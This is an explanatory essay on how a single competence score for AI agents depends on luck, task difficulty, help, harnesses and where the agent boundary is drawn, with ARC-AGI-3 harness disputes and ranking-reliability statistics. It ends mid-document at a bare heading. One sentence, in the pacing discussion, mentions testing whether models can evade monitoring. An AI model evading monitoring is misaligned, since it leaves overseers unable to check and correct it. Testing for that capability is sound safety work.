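# Scoring an agent's general competence with one number: how to account for luck, task difficulty and help

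## What a score for an agent summarises

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them to pursue a goal. People, robots and programs that repair software are all agents. A competence score is a single number that sums up how well an agent does across many tasks. Exam marks and chess ratings are familiar examples. The usual score for an AI system is the share of tasks it completes in a benchmark, which is a fixed collection of test tasks. But whether an agent completes a task also depends on the task itself, the circumstances, the help the agent gets, and chance.

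Suppose three programs each get one attempt to fix a software bug, and all three succeed. The first made a random edit that happened to work. The second only had to correct a misspelt variable name. The third found a note in the file that identified the faulty line. Each scores one out of one, but an observer learns little from that score about how competent the program is.

A success is evidence of competence only to the extent that competent agents are more likely than incompetent ones to achieve it. Suppose competent programs fix the misspelling 99% of the time and incompetent ones 95%. An observer who initially gave the second program a 50% chance of being competent should raise that estimate to 51% after seeing it succeed. On a harder repair, where the rates are 80% and 10%, a success should raise the estimate from 50% to 89%. A hint can make the harder repair a less informative test.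 If the note raises the rates to 90% and 75%, a success should raise the estimate only to 55%. Luck is more likely to mislead an observer who looks at many programs. If ten incompetent programs each have a 10% chance at the hard repair, there is a 65% chance that at least one succeeds.

### The success mapping

The success mapping S(a, t, c, h) is the probability that agent a succeeds at task t in circumstances c with help h. Each attempt is a random draw with that probability, so if S is 0.9, the agent fails about one time in ten even when nothing else changes. Where a task allows partial success, S is the expected degree of success instead.

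An agent's score can depend a good deal on the setting, even when the work stays the same. *WorkWorlds* (2026), a test of office work, ran agents on eight tasks in two settings: one with the records of a whole company, and a smaller one cut to fit the task. Agents scored higher in the smaller environment on seven of the eight tasks. When they found the evidence they needed, they passed 84.2% of the checks in the full company and 82.7% in the smaller environment. They did worse in the full company because they more often failed to find that evidence. This caused 175 failed checks there, against 63 in the smaller environment, although agents in the full company opened nearly twice as many files and records per run. A score from the smaller environment would mostly leave out the agents' ability to search.

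A score, then, is a rule that takes the whole success mapping of an agent and returns one number. The commonest rule fixes the circumstances at some c\* and the help at some h\*, gives each task t a weight w(t), with the weights adding up to 1, and takes the weighted average:

score(a) = Σ w(t) · S(a, t, c\*, h\*)

Nobody observes S directly. An evaluator sees successes and failures and uses their frequency as an estimate.

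Suppose agent A succeeds at 90% of software repairs and 30% of research tasks, while agent B succeeds at 60% of repairs and 70% of research tasks. If the two kinds of task have equal weight, A scores 60% and B scores 65%. An agent C that succeeded at 65% of each would tie with B, but C would be the better choice for someone who needed only repairs, and B for someone who needed only research.

The same loss occurs within a single kind of task. In *Not a Number*, Burnell, Burden and colleagues (2022) describe two self-driving cars with similar success rates over many trips. One drives almost perfectly in good visibility but struggles on winding roads in heavy fog. The other copes with most weather but occasionally crashes, seemingly at random. An operator could keep the first car off the road on foggy days, but has no comparable precaution for the second.

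### Competence and intelligence

S describes what an agent gets done, not how well it thinks. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the difference with an agent that loses its legs. Its cognition is unchanged, but it can now achieve far fewer goals in most environments. Its competence has therefore dropped, but it would be odd to say that its intelligence has too. For this reason, the post argues that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's well-known definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, fits general competence better.

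On this view, an agent's competence depends on several things, including its sensors, its limbs or other means of acting, its processing speed and its storage. A researcher can ask what happens when one of these changes and the others do not. The post uses "intelligence" only for the process by which an agent builds and revises its understanding of the world. That process may contribute nothing visible to a given success, because an agent whose understanding already suits a stable environment can do well there without learning anything. If the agent then goes blind in one eye, it needs intelligence to adjust. A reader objected in the comments that people already use "intelligence" for any cognitive capacity, so restricting it to one of them invites confusion. This objection is about the word and does not affect the example of the legs.

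The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel makes a similar point in *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power* (2026). He observes that if intelligence is the ability to achieve one's goals across many domains, then Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. A head of state achieves much through other people, and an observer who credits all of it to the leader's mind has confused a with c and h. *Disentangling Competence and Intelligence* makes the same objection to the idea that companies are already superintelligent. A company can outperform any single person in many fields, but it also acts on the world by quite different means, and one would have to account for those before attributing the difference to intelligence.

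A score built from successes measures competence under stated conditions. Inferring intelligence from it requires a further argument about what the other inputs contributed. Competence is no less important than intelligence, though. Someone hiring a courier cares whether the parcel arrives, and that depends partly on the courier's physical ability.

### Performance as a production function

Economists use production functions to describe how output depends on several inputs, such as a factory's labour, machines and materials. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson proposed treating intelligence the same way, in a comment on "Efficient Cross-Domain Optimization", an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI. Yudkowsky had suggested measuring how strongly a system steers the world towards outcomes it prefers, then dividing by the resources it used. Hanson thought the division made little sense.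 He argued that it would be better to write output on a given task as a function of the system's inputs and features, and to use partial derivatives to measure how much output changes when one of them changes and the others stay fixed.

The success mapping is a production function of this kind, with the chance of success as the output. Many of its inputs come in steps, so the partial derivative becomes a plain difference. The effect of a hint on agent a, for example, is

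S(a, t, c, with hint) − S(a, t, c, without hint)

and the effect of swapping one agent for another is S(a, t, c, h) − S(b, t, c, h), with the same task, circumstances and help on both sides.

Yudkowsky (2008) replied in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* that a partial derivative also divides extra output by extra resource, and asked whether this was much less naive. He admitted that his own division was crude. His measure counts in bits. Each bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved, so at 40 bits that share is about one in a trillion. Suppose one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Their ratios of bits to operations are equal, but the minds may not be equally well designed. He doubted, though, that production functions would handle the inputs and outputs of thought any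 better, because these are rarely interchangeable. Two copies of a file are worth about as much as one, and a unique essay that draws on a thousand unique memories has no obvious unit of input. Market prices could supply a common unit, but the valuation would then be left to whoever sets the prices.

Hanson's proposal is better for description, because changing one input at a time shows which input made the difference, which a ratio of totals cannot do. But it does not yield a single number, and Hanson acknowledged that it is hard to group varied tasks and inputs sensibly and to decide which inputs count as the system's intelligence. The effect of one input also depends on the level of the others, a familiar problem in estimating production functions.

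*Success Is Not Self-Explanatory* (Luo and Peng, 2026) shows how large that dependence can be for language models. Luo and Peng gave three models questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia passages. In one condition the models had only the information the test intended. In another they also had a planted source containing the correct answer, and in a third they had a matching source with a wrong answer. The models did 19.1 to 25.9 percentage points better with the right answer planted than with the wrong one. Without a planted source, the larger of two related models led the smaller by 5.0 points. With the correct answer planted, the larger model scored 0.6 points lower, too small a difference to show that the order had reversed. The larger model's advantage can therefore be stated only for a specified kind of help.

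In his reply, Yudkowsky also allowed that he might have to settle for a partial ordering of intelligences, in which one system ranks above another if it performs better with the same resources, and many pairs have no ranking. The success mapping gives a partial ordering too. If one agent does at least as well as another on every task, under all the same conditions, and better on some, it is more competent, and no weighting of tasks can put it behind. But agents A and B each beat the other in some cases, so any number that ranks them has to depend on something besides their success rates.

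### Why people want one number anyway

Some decisions need a complete ranking. A company that will pay for only one agent must choose between the candidates, and a public leaderboard must list them in some order. But a ranking alone doesn't show whether it compares models or complete systems. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two language models that score 62 and 58 on the same benchmark. Each model runs inside a harness, the software that runs its loop and gives it tools. If both used the same harness, the gap supports a conclusion about the models under that setup. If each team built its own harness, the gap is between two complete systems, and the model that scored 58 might be the better one.

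Forecasters want one number for a different reason. They need a scale that lasts long enough to show a trend, and AI benchmarks seldom do. *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an essay from the newsletter Second Thoughts, explains that models soon come close to full marks on each new test. Researchers then write a harder one whose scores can't be compared with the old ones. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, addressed this by placing tasks from three benchmarks on one scale, the time a human expert needs for each. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) serves a similar purpose by combining results from many benchmarks into one figure. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that the ECI scores of Anthropic's models have risen about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did before. Such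 a finding would be hard to state or debate using forty separate test results.

A rule such as "stop here until the safety work has caught up" also needs a measurable threshold. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes using pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a language model predicts text after the first stage of its training. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, wants developers to compare themselves on this measure and use it to inform shared safety standards. Jared Kaplan, his counterpart at Anthropic, agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and good for forecasting. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that loss does not depend on the second stage of training, reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving science problems.

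The figures in Kaplan's reply illustrate the difficulty. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) gives them in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. The index column uses Anthropic's version of the ECI.

| OpenAI model | Pretraining loss (lower is better) | Capability index (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

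A limit set at a loss of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, the more capable model. Loss is a feature of one input to the success mapping, while the index summarises the mapping's output. The two can diverge whenever another input changes, as one did between GPT-4o and o1. Kaplan would rather combine several safeguards than base a limit on loss alone. These include capability benchmarks run after training and direct tests of whether models can evade monitoring.

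### What someone has to decide first

Each symbol in the formula for a score requires a decision from the evaluator. For a, the evaluator must decide what counts as part of the agent, which for a program means whether to include its harness and tools. This problem is acute in robotics. One robot may succeed because it has a strong motor-control model, another because a planning program coordinates several weaker skills and recovers when they fail. *Towards Agentic Robots* (2026) concludes that success on the task cannot show which part was responsible, and recommends that evaluators report the resources each system had, including computing costs, extra observations and human assistance.

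To set c\* and h\*, the evaluator must choose which conditions to hold fixed, how much help to allow, and whether to lower the score when an agent uses that help. Suppose B reached its 70% on research tasks with a human on call to answer questions, while A worked alone. The two figures are then values of the success mapping at different levels of help, so the 65% and 60% calculated from them do not compare the agents on equal terms.

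An evaluator needs enough attempts to estimate S. If A tries ten research tasks and has a 30% chance at each, it will succeed at five or more about 15% of the time, and may then look much better than it is. The evaluator also has to account for task difficulty. A's 30% might mean that research tasks are harder than repairs in general, or only that they are harder for A, and B's results are some evidence for the second.

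The remaining choice is which tasks to include and what weights w(t) to give them, which can change a score without any change in the agent. Burnell and colleagues imagine an agent that finds its way to a reward in half of 100 trials. If it also passes 1,000 added trials in which the reward is directly in front of it, its success rate rises to 95%, though it is no better at navigating. The weights also determine whether A or B ranks higher. B leads when repairs and research count equally, but A leads once repairs carry more than four sevenths of the weight.

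## Where the agent ends and its surroundings begin

The agent is one of the four inputs to the success mapping, and to identify it the observer has to draw an agent boundary, a line between the agent and its surroundings. There is often more than one sensible place to draw it. Suppose a language model answers questions using a search program. If the search program is outside the boundary, it counts as help, and the success rate is S(model, t, c, search). If it is inside, the same rate is S(model with search, t, c, no help). The observed successes and failures are the same either way, but in the first case they are evidence about the model, and in the second about the larger system that includes the search program.

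The boundary also determines whether a fair comparison gives every model the same search program or lets each developer use its own. Moving the boundary can therefore reverse a ranking without changing any individual success rate.

### The argument for extended intelligence

We could also draw the boundary much further out. Barack and Jaegle (2022), in *Extended Intelligence*, argue that intelligence always belongs to an agent together with its context, which may include tools, other agents, a language and the physical environment. They use "intelligence" to mean the disposition to perform tasks successfully, so their thesis is about competence.

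A disposition is a tendency that something can have without ever showing it. A fragile glass is disposed to break even if it never leaves the cupboard, and a student who is good at mathematics could solve problems she has not yet seen. Barack and Jaegle prefer to define intelligence as a disposition rather than a mechanism, because very different mechanisms, such as a brain and an artificial neural network, can be equally good at a task. Dispositions also come in degrees above some minimum, so a cook who makes bad pancakes still has some ability to make them, while a rock has no ability to play tennis.

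Barack and Jaegle's next premise is that every disposition makes some "if" sentence true. A fragile glass, for example, would break if something hit it. Philosophers have devised apparent counterexamples, such as a wire that goes dead whenever someone connects it to a battery. A "fink" is their term for whatever blocks a disposition just when it would show. Barack and Jaegle reply that ordinary wires don't do this, and that adding a fink produces a different system. They argue that nothing can be its own fink, because the "if" sentence would then be false of it and it would lack the disposition. This gives them a test. If an observer credits something with a disposition that it would fail to show even without outside interference, then either it lacks the disposition or the observer has picked out the wrong system.

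They illustrate the test with a battery, a copper wire and a bulb socket. When connected, these parts have a disposition to light any working bulb that someone screws in. The battery can produce current, the wire can carry it and the socket can pass it to a bulb, but no single part or pair of parts can light a bulb without the rest. The three single parts and the three pairs therefore all fail the test, so the disposition belongs to the whole circuit.

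Barack and Jaegle then claim that agents are like the parts of the circuit. Agents usually perform much worse outside a context that suits them. Barack and Jaegle adapt a thought experiment by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers about people with Alzheimer's disease. In their version, Notto finds his way around Manhattan with a notebook. Otto has no notebook, but the street grid limits how far he can stray, and he reaches his museum after some backtracking. Wotto is in the woods, has lost his phone and can only wander. Without the notebook, Notto would do no better than Otto, and without the grid, Otto could not navigate at all. Barack and Jaegle conclude that the system that navigates is Otto-in-Manhattan. More generally, every agent fails the test on its own, because it can't do anything unless some part of its context is present.

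An obvious difficulty, which Barack and Jaegle call profound, is that a system can need something that isn't part of it. A plant needs carbon dioxide to produce oxygen, but carbon dioxide in the air is not part of the plant, so why should a notebook be part of the system that navigates? They reply that anything an agent needs for every kind of task is outside the system. Otto needs oxygen for navigation, tennis and mathematics, so oxygen is outside. The notebook and the street grid matter only for particular kinds of task, so they are part of the system. Barack and Jaegle do not claim that this rule settles every case.

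They infer from this that intelligence is incommensurable, meaning that any measure of it is relative to an agent and a context. They imagine Fred, a master maker of stone axes in the Middle Palaeolithic, and George, who pushes buttons in a factory in the year 3000. George makes far better tools with less effort. He would easily beat Fred on a modern aptitude test but would score low on a test of the skills that mattered in Fred's world. On their view, the two men can't be ranked independently of their surroundings, and artificial general intelligence in the strict sense, an agent that does well at tasks in general, is impossible.

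### Agents that succeed in many contexts

Some systems, however, keep succeeding when the context changes, and this puts different amounts of pressure on the premises.

The premise that intelligence is a disposition holds, but it does not favour the extended view. Dispositions can be broad, and Barack and Jaegle themselves point out that glass breaks under a vast range of conditions, from a fall off a countertop to a blow from a hammer. Nobody concludes that fragility belongs to the glass and the hammer together. The variety of things that break the glass is a reason to attribute fragility to the glass, and an agent's success in a wide variety of settings is likewise a reason to attribute intelligence to the agent.

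Performance tends to drop in a new context, but some agents are affected more than others. Suppose one agent succeeds at 80%, 76% and 78% of the same tasks in three settings, while another succeeds at 95%, 20% and 10%. Calling the first agent "about 78% successful" without naming the setting loses very little information, but a description of the second has to include the setting. Barack and Jaegle discuss a similar pair, the Resilient Expert and the Fragile Genius, and say correctly that ranking them requires deciding how to combine contexts. But both agents in the numerical example faced the same three settings, so the difference in their sensitivity to context must come from the agents.

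The weakest step in the argument is from needing a context to belonging with it. Every navigator needs some surroundings, but it does not follow that any navigator needs particular ones. Barack and Jaegle draw this distinction elsewhere when they say that a city dweller must have some neighbour, but that no specific individual has to be that neighbour. A capable traveller who loses a notebook can buy a map or ask a passer-by, whereas nothing in the circuit can replace the missing wire. In a footnote, Barack and Jaegle grant that Wotto, if he were well, could learn to find his way by bent twigs or the angle of the sun. If a healthy hiker gets out of the same woods in which Wotto is lost, the difference lies in the hikers.

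The rule about notebooks and oxygen then weakens the case for extended intelligence. The fewer special supports an agent needs for particular tasks, the less of its context the rule counts as part of the system, and for a sufficiently versatile agent it would count almost none. Extended intelligence is thus a good description of agents that depend on particular supports, but it describes agents that can replace them poorly. An evaluator can find out which kind an agent is by removing the supports.

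Barack and Jaegle argue for incommensurability but accept that evaluators can compare agents once they fix the context and the set of tasks. They insist only that the result is performance on that evaluation, which may not carry over to anything else.

Barack and Jaegle argue that an AI that outperforms the best humans at everything people now do could exist only in a changed world, where people would have it among their tools, as George has his factory. That is a fair point about how much people could get done with AI. But an observer could also compare the AI with a human in that world who has no access to it, using the same tasks for both, and get an answer.

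### Boundaries as reference frames

Barack and Jaegle treat the extent of an intelligent system as a fact about the world, although they say they would not mind if someone used "agent" for the whole agent-in-context. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) leave more to the observer. They work in reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn to make decisions from rewards. They start from a common definition of agency, in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts what it does in pursuit of that goal. They argue that an observer cannot check any of these four conditions without some prior commitment, and they call the set of commitments a reference frame.

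The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick. Depending on the activity, the stick can count as part of what the person senses and acts with, or as another object in the surroundings. The same choice arises in software. The computer scientist Nan Jiang considered a learning program that processes its observations with a neural network. An observer can draw the agent's boundary around the whole network and its random-number generator, or around only the last few layers, so that the earlier layers belong to the environment. Jiang showed that this choice changes quantities that researchers normally treat as belonging to the agent, including its optimal policy, the best available rule for choosing actions.

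The other conditions raise similar problems. A wall knocked down by a wrecking ball does not seem to be the source of its own movement, but the result of a formal test for sources of action depends on which variables the observer includes. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20°C can be described as having the goal of 20°C, so the observer needs a rule for which goals are meaningful. A program that always responds to the same input with the same action is adaptive in that its actions vary with its inputs, but fixed in that its rule for choosing actions never changes.

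Abel and colleagues offer a philosophical argument and leave a formal proof to later work. They also call the choice of frame arbitrary, which is too strong when a score has a purpose. A company buying a model and its harness as one product needs a boundary around both, while a developer planning to put a model into an existing harness needs one around the model. Abel and colleagues do ask how to choose a frame, and mention the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of asking when it is useful to regard something as an agent, but they leave the question open.

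An agent's score depends on where evaluators draw its boundary, much as a passenger's speed depends on whether it is measured against the train or the ground. Anyone who knows the train's speed can convert one figure into the other, but evaluators have no such conversion for agent boundaries. In 2026 this became a practical problem for one of the best-known AI benchmarks.

### The ARC-AGI-3 dispute

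The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded to run tests of general intelligence, released a set of puzzle games in March 2026. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes games played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning. Ten members of the public tried each game, and at least two of them solved it completely on first sight. The best AI model at launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%.

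The score compares the number of actions an AI takes with the number that a typical successful human tester needed:

level score = (human actions ÷ AI actions)²

An AI that takes 100 actions where the human took 10 therefore scores 1% for the level. Later levels count for more, unfinished levels score nothing, and the foundation caps the credit for beating the human figure. Only moves that affect the game count as actions, so an AI can reason and call tools without lowering its score. The formula therefore already contains an agent boundary, and it counts only the actions that cross it.

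The foundation decided that its official leaderboard would give every model the same short prompt, with no tools and no special harness. It wanted to know how well an AI handles a problem that nobody has prepared it for, and feared that scores achieved with a harness would reflect the ingenuity of the people who built it. It had some evidence for this. It hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tested those harnesses on the rest. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but stayed at 0% on another. The model could evidently read the grid and operate the controls, but its gains from the harness did not carry over from game to game.

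Even so, some software, called a harness, had to pass each new grid to the model and control how much of the earlier play the model could still see. The dispute was about this harness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had solved a longstanding open problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game, but it scored only 7.8% on the official leaderboard. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributed the low score to the official harness. After every move, the harness threw away the model's private reasoning and kept only the moves and some brief notes, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages, which removed Sol's early moves in long games.

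OpenAI turned on two settings for Sol. One kept its reasoning from one move to the next, and the other, compaction, replaced the history with a summary when it grew too long. On the 25 public demonstration games, Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text. The scoring is so strict that OpenAI put the average human tester's score at only 48%. OpenAI published only the settings' combined effect, so the contribution of each is unknown.

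OpenAI argued that it trains its models to work with both settings and uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent, so a test without the settings measured a system that its customers do not normally use. The human baseline supports this argument. The people in the foundation's testing centre remembered their thoughts from one move to the next, and nobody would have considered the test more neutral if those thoughts had been erased.

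Chollet largely accepted the point. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that a developer offers to all its users. He acknowledged that this could create "a potential parity issue" between developers, but thought it tolerable if they reported the settings and costs clearly. The foundation had taken a similar position in its launch paper, where it treated whatever ran behind a developer's public interface as part of the model, even hidden tools. It also predicted that the best general ideas from harnesses would end up behind that interface, as step-by-step reasoning had with OpenAI's o1. Both sides could accept that rule and still disagree about whether a model's memory counted as part of the model.

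The headline claim that Sol had beaten Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was less well supported. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported an official score of 30.2% for Opus 5, which came from the standard harness and the leaderboard's unpublished semi-private games. Sol's 38.3% came from different settings and the public games. It is also unclear which games are harder. The foundation first described the public games as easier, but ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* now describes them as harder. With the official harness, Sol did better on the public games.

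*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, by Zeng, Wang and colleagues, describes a harness called Schema in which the model writes a game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens, and uses it to plan. With Schema, Sol scored 95.35% on the public games, using the same weights (the numbers fixed by training) as when it scored 13.3%. Part of the increase may come from reruns, since the team repeated any game with a score below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result. Schema is also the kind of harness that Chollet wanted to exclude. The 95.35% is a score for Sol and Schema together, and it would be a mistake to record it as Sol's own.

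### GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses

*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports ARC Prize's September 2026 tests of the model on the semi-private games, using two harnesses that give it different kinds of memory. The standard harness lets the model carry forward whatever notes it writes for itself. The provider's adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The foundation ran each harness at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

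| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider's adapter | Cost | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |

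The harness and the effort setting interact, in the statistical sense that the effect of each depends on the other. The choice of effort moves the score by 45 points with the standard harness and by about 3 with the adapter. The adapter adds 36 points at maximum effort and 80 at low effort, so scores from one harness can't be converted to the other by adding a fixed number of points. More effort does not always help. With the standard harness, Astra scored twice as high with no extra reasoning as it did at low effort.

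A plausible explanation is that a model which loses its reasoning after every move needs extra thinking time to reconstruct it, while a model that keeps its reasoning has less to reconstruct. Some of the interaction, though, arises because scores can't exceed 100%, so a model that already scores 96.7% can gain at most 3.3 points. Going from no reasoning to maximum effort closed 42% of the gap to a perfect score with the standard harness and 58% with the adapter, so by this measure effort mattered at least as much with the adapter. However, ARC Prize uses a single run for each score, and differences of a point or two among the adapter results may be chance.

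The standard harness is simple for the evaluator, but the adapter was also cheaper at every setting. With the adapter, Astra used 49% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) and finished about 3.7 times faster on the 167 combinations of game and effort level that it solved with both harnesses.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement gave only the higher figure, 99.9%. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own launch coverage, compared this with Sol's 7.8%. Those two scores differ in both model and harness. With the standard harness for both models, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, a gain of 54.9 points. The other 37.2 points appeared when Astra switched to the adapter. This split depends on which change is made first, and separating the contributions of models and harnesses properly requires results from many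 combinations of the two.

ARC Prize also ran Astra in PRO-LONG, a harness with a sandbox where the model could write and run code. In a maze game with guards, Astra wrote one program to navigate, another to handle combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. ARC Prize attributed the results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad. This suggests a workable rule for comparisons with people, which is to count something as part of the AI if its counterpart was part of the people tested. By that rule, memory of one's own reasoning is part of the agent, but a code interpreter is not. The rule leaves some cases unsettled, such as the maze programs, which are partly Astra's own work and partly a product of the sandbox.

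### Publishing both scores

ARC Prize decided to report results from both harnesses from then on and to label each result. In its view, the standard harness shows how models compare through the same minimal interface, while the adapter shows how well a model does with the memory features its developer built for it. ARC Prize still believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface.

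Using both the standard harness and the adapter is better than choosing one, but the standard harness is still not neutral. It gives every model the same software, but losing its reasoning hurts a model more if its developer trained it to rely on that reasoning. The adapter avoids this handicap, but its score also reflects the developer's engineering. That is appropriate for a customer who will use both the model and that engineering, but it makes the score harder to interpret for a researcher who wants to know whether the model itself has improved.

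Results from November 2026 show how differently the two scores can behave near the top of the scale. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the figures from ARC Prize:

| Model | Standard harness | Cost | Provider's adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | $24,200 | 100.0% | $4,100 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 54.9% | $5,500 | 98.2% | $1,500 |

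With the adapter, the new Astra scored 0.1 points above its predecessor's best and 1.8 points above the cheaper Sol. With the standard harness, those margins were 7.6 and 15.4 points. The adapter results are now of little use for judging which of these models is better, except on cost, but they do establish that such systems can master the games. The standard harness still separates the models, and it also shows how much GPT-6.2 Astra relies on the adapter's memory features, since without them it scores 29.7 points lower.

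## Which conditions to hold fixed

Wherever an evaluator draws the agent boundary, everything outside it still has some value during the test. A language model runs in some harness, gets its instructions in some wording and has to stop after some amount of time. An evaluator can treat a factor like this in three ways. Taking the harness as the example, let S(a, t, k) be the success rate of model a on task t in harness k when nothing else changes. The evaluator can

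- fix the harness at one choice k\* and report S(a, t, k\*);
- average over harnesses and report Σ p(k) · S(a, t, k), where the weights p(k) add up to 1; or
- maximise, and report the highest S(a, t, k) for any harness on a stated list.

The fixed score suits a company that already runs harness k\* and only has to choose a model for it. The average suits someone who expects to encounter harness k with probability p(k), such as a regulator judging a model that thousands of firms will install in their own software. The maximum suits a buyer who can choose a harness for each model.

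### Different winners from the same results

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Right Fit*, ran five models in each of four harnesses. Two of the models had these percentage scores on ALE-CLI, a benchmark of professional computer work:

| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | PI | openJiuwen | Average | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 51.7 | 46.1 | 47.8 | 48.3 | 48.5 | 51.7 |
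| Kimi K3 | 39.2 | 41.7 | 48.0 | 54.9 | 46.0 | 54.9 |

GLM-5.3 wins if the evaluator fixes OpenHands or averages with equal weights. Kimi K3 wins if the evaluator fixes openJiuwen or takes each model's best result. Equal weighting is also a choice, and Kimi K3 has the higher average if openJiuwen carries more than about 46% of the weight and the other three share the rest equally.

Li and colleagues counted one run per task and did not measure run-to-run variation, so the 2.5-point gap between the averages may be chance. Some of their reversals are much larger. On 63 difficult command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 scored 36 to GPT-6 Astra's 31 in OpenHands, but 19 to GPT-6 Astra's 38 in PI.

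Using a model's maximum score across harnesses needs the most care. Suppose a model has a 50% chance at each of 100 tasks in all four harnesses. Its best result will still average about 55%, because the evaluator picks the luckiest of the four. Choosing the harness on one set of tasks and scoring the model on another removes this bias. A model that runs in more harnesses also has more chances at a high score. Claude and GPT also ran in their developers' own harnesses, so each had five chances while the other models had four.

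The evaluator also has to say how often the buyer can switch harnesses. Suppose a model solves 80% of repairs and 20% of research tasks in one harness, and the reverse in another. On an equal mix of the two kinds of task, the model scores 50% with either harness alone, but 80% if the buyer can choose the harness for each task.

Researchers faced the same choice earlier with the wording of instructions. *State of What Art?* (2024) compared 16 models on many paraphrases of each instruction. On most tasks, the top three models under the original wording were not the top three by average or maximum score across paraphrases. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) uses different points in the distribution of scores across prompts to represent different users. The median describes typical performance, the 95th percentile shows what an expert prompt writer might achieve, and the 5th shows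 roughly how badly someone with no such experience might do.

A large change in rank can come from a small change in score, though. In *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, changing the prompt moved some of the 15 models by up to seven places in the overall ranking. But the typical model's score varied by only 0.034 between prompts, compared with a gap of 0.242 between the best and worst models. The models in the middle were so close together that a change of 0.01 or 0.02 could move one past several others.

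### Ranking models and ranking systems

The evidence on how much harnesses matter is mixed. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) compared three models on 36 AI research tasks in three harness settings, and the models ranked in the same order in each. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found that changing the harness moved a model's pass rate by at most 8 points, but changed the number of tokens per solved task by a factor of up to 40. Under a tight token limit, a harness that uses more tokens could therefore solve fewer tasks. But *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a public leaderboard on which Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in one harness and 34% in another.

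Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, offer a way to tell in advance how much a ranking of models depends on the harness. They use generalizability theory, a branch of statistics that splits the variation in scores by source. For a test with n tasks and m harnesses,

reliability = V(model) ÷ [V(model) + V(model × task)/n + V(model × harness)/m + V(rest)/(nm)]

Here V(model) is the variance between models that persists across tasks and harnesses, and V(model × harness) measures how much particular models suit particular harnesses. A reliability of 1 means the ranking reflects only the persistent differences. Adding tasks shrinks every unwanted term except V(model × harness)/m, where m is the number of harnesses. If V(model) and V(model × harness) are equal, reliability can't exceed 0.67 with two harnesses or 0.89 with eight, however many tasks the test has.

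Hardy and colleagues applied this to nine benchmarks. Reliability was between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking complete systems, each a fixed pair of model and harness, but only between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, adding infinitely many tasks would raise the reliability of model rankings only from 0.148 to 0.153. Most of the benchmarks had only two harnesses, so the estimates of harness effects are rough. The same benchmark results are still far stronger evidence that one system beats another than that one model beats another, and an evaluator who wants to compare models should add harnesses before adding tasks.

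### Seat, shape and situation

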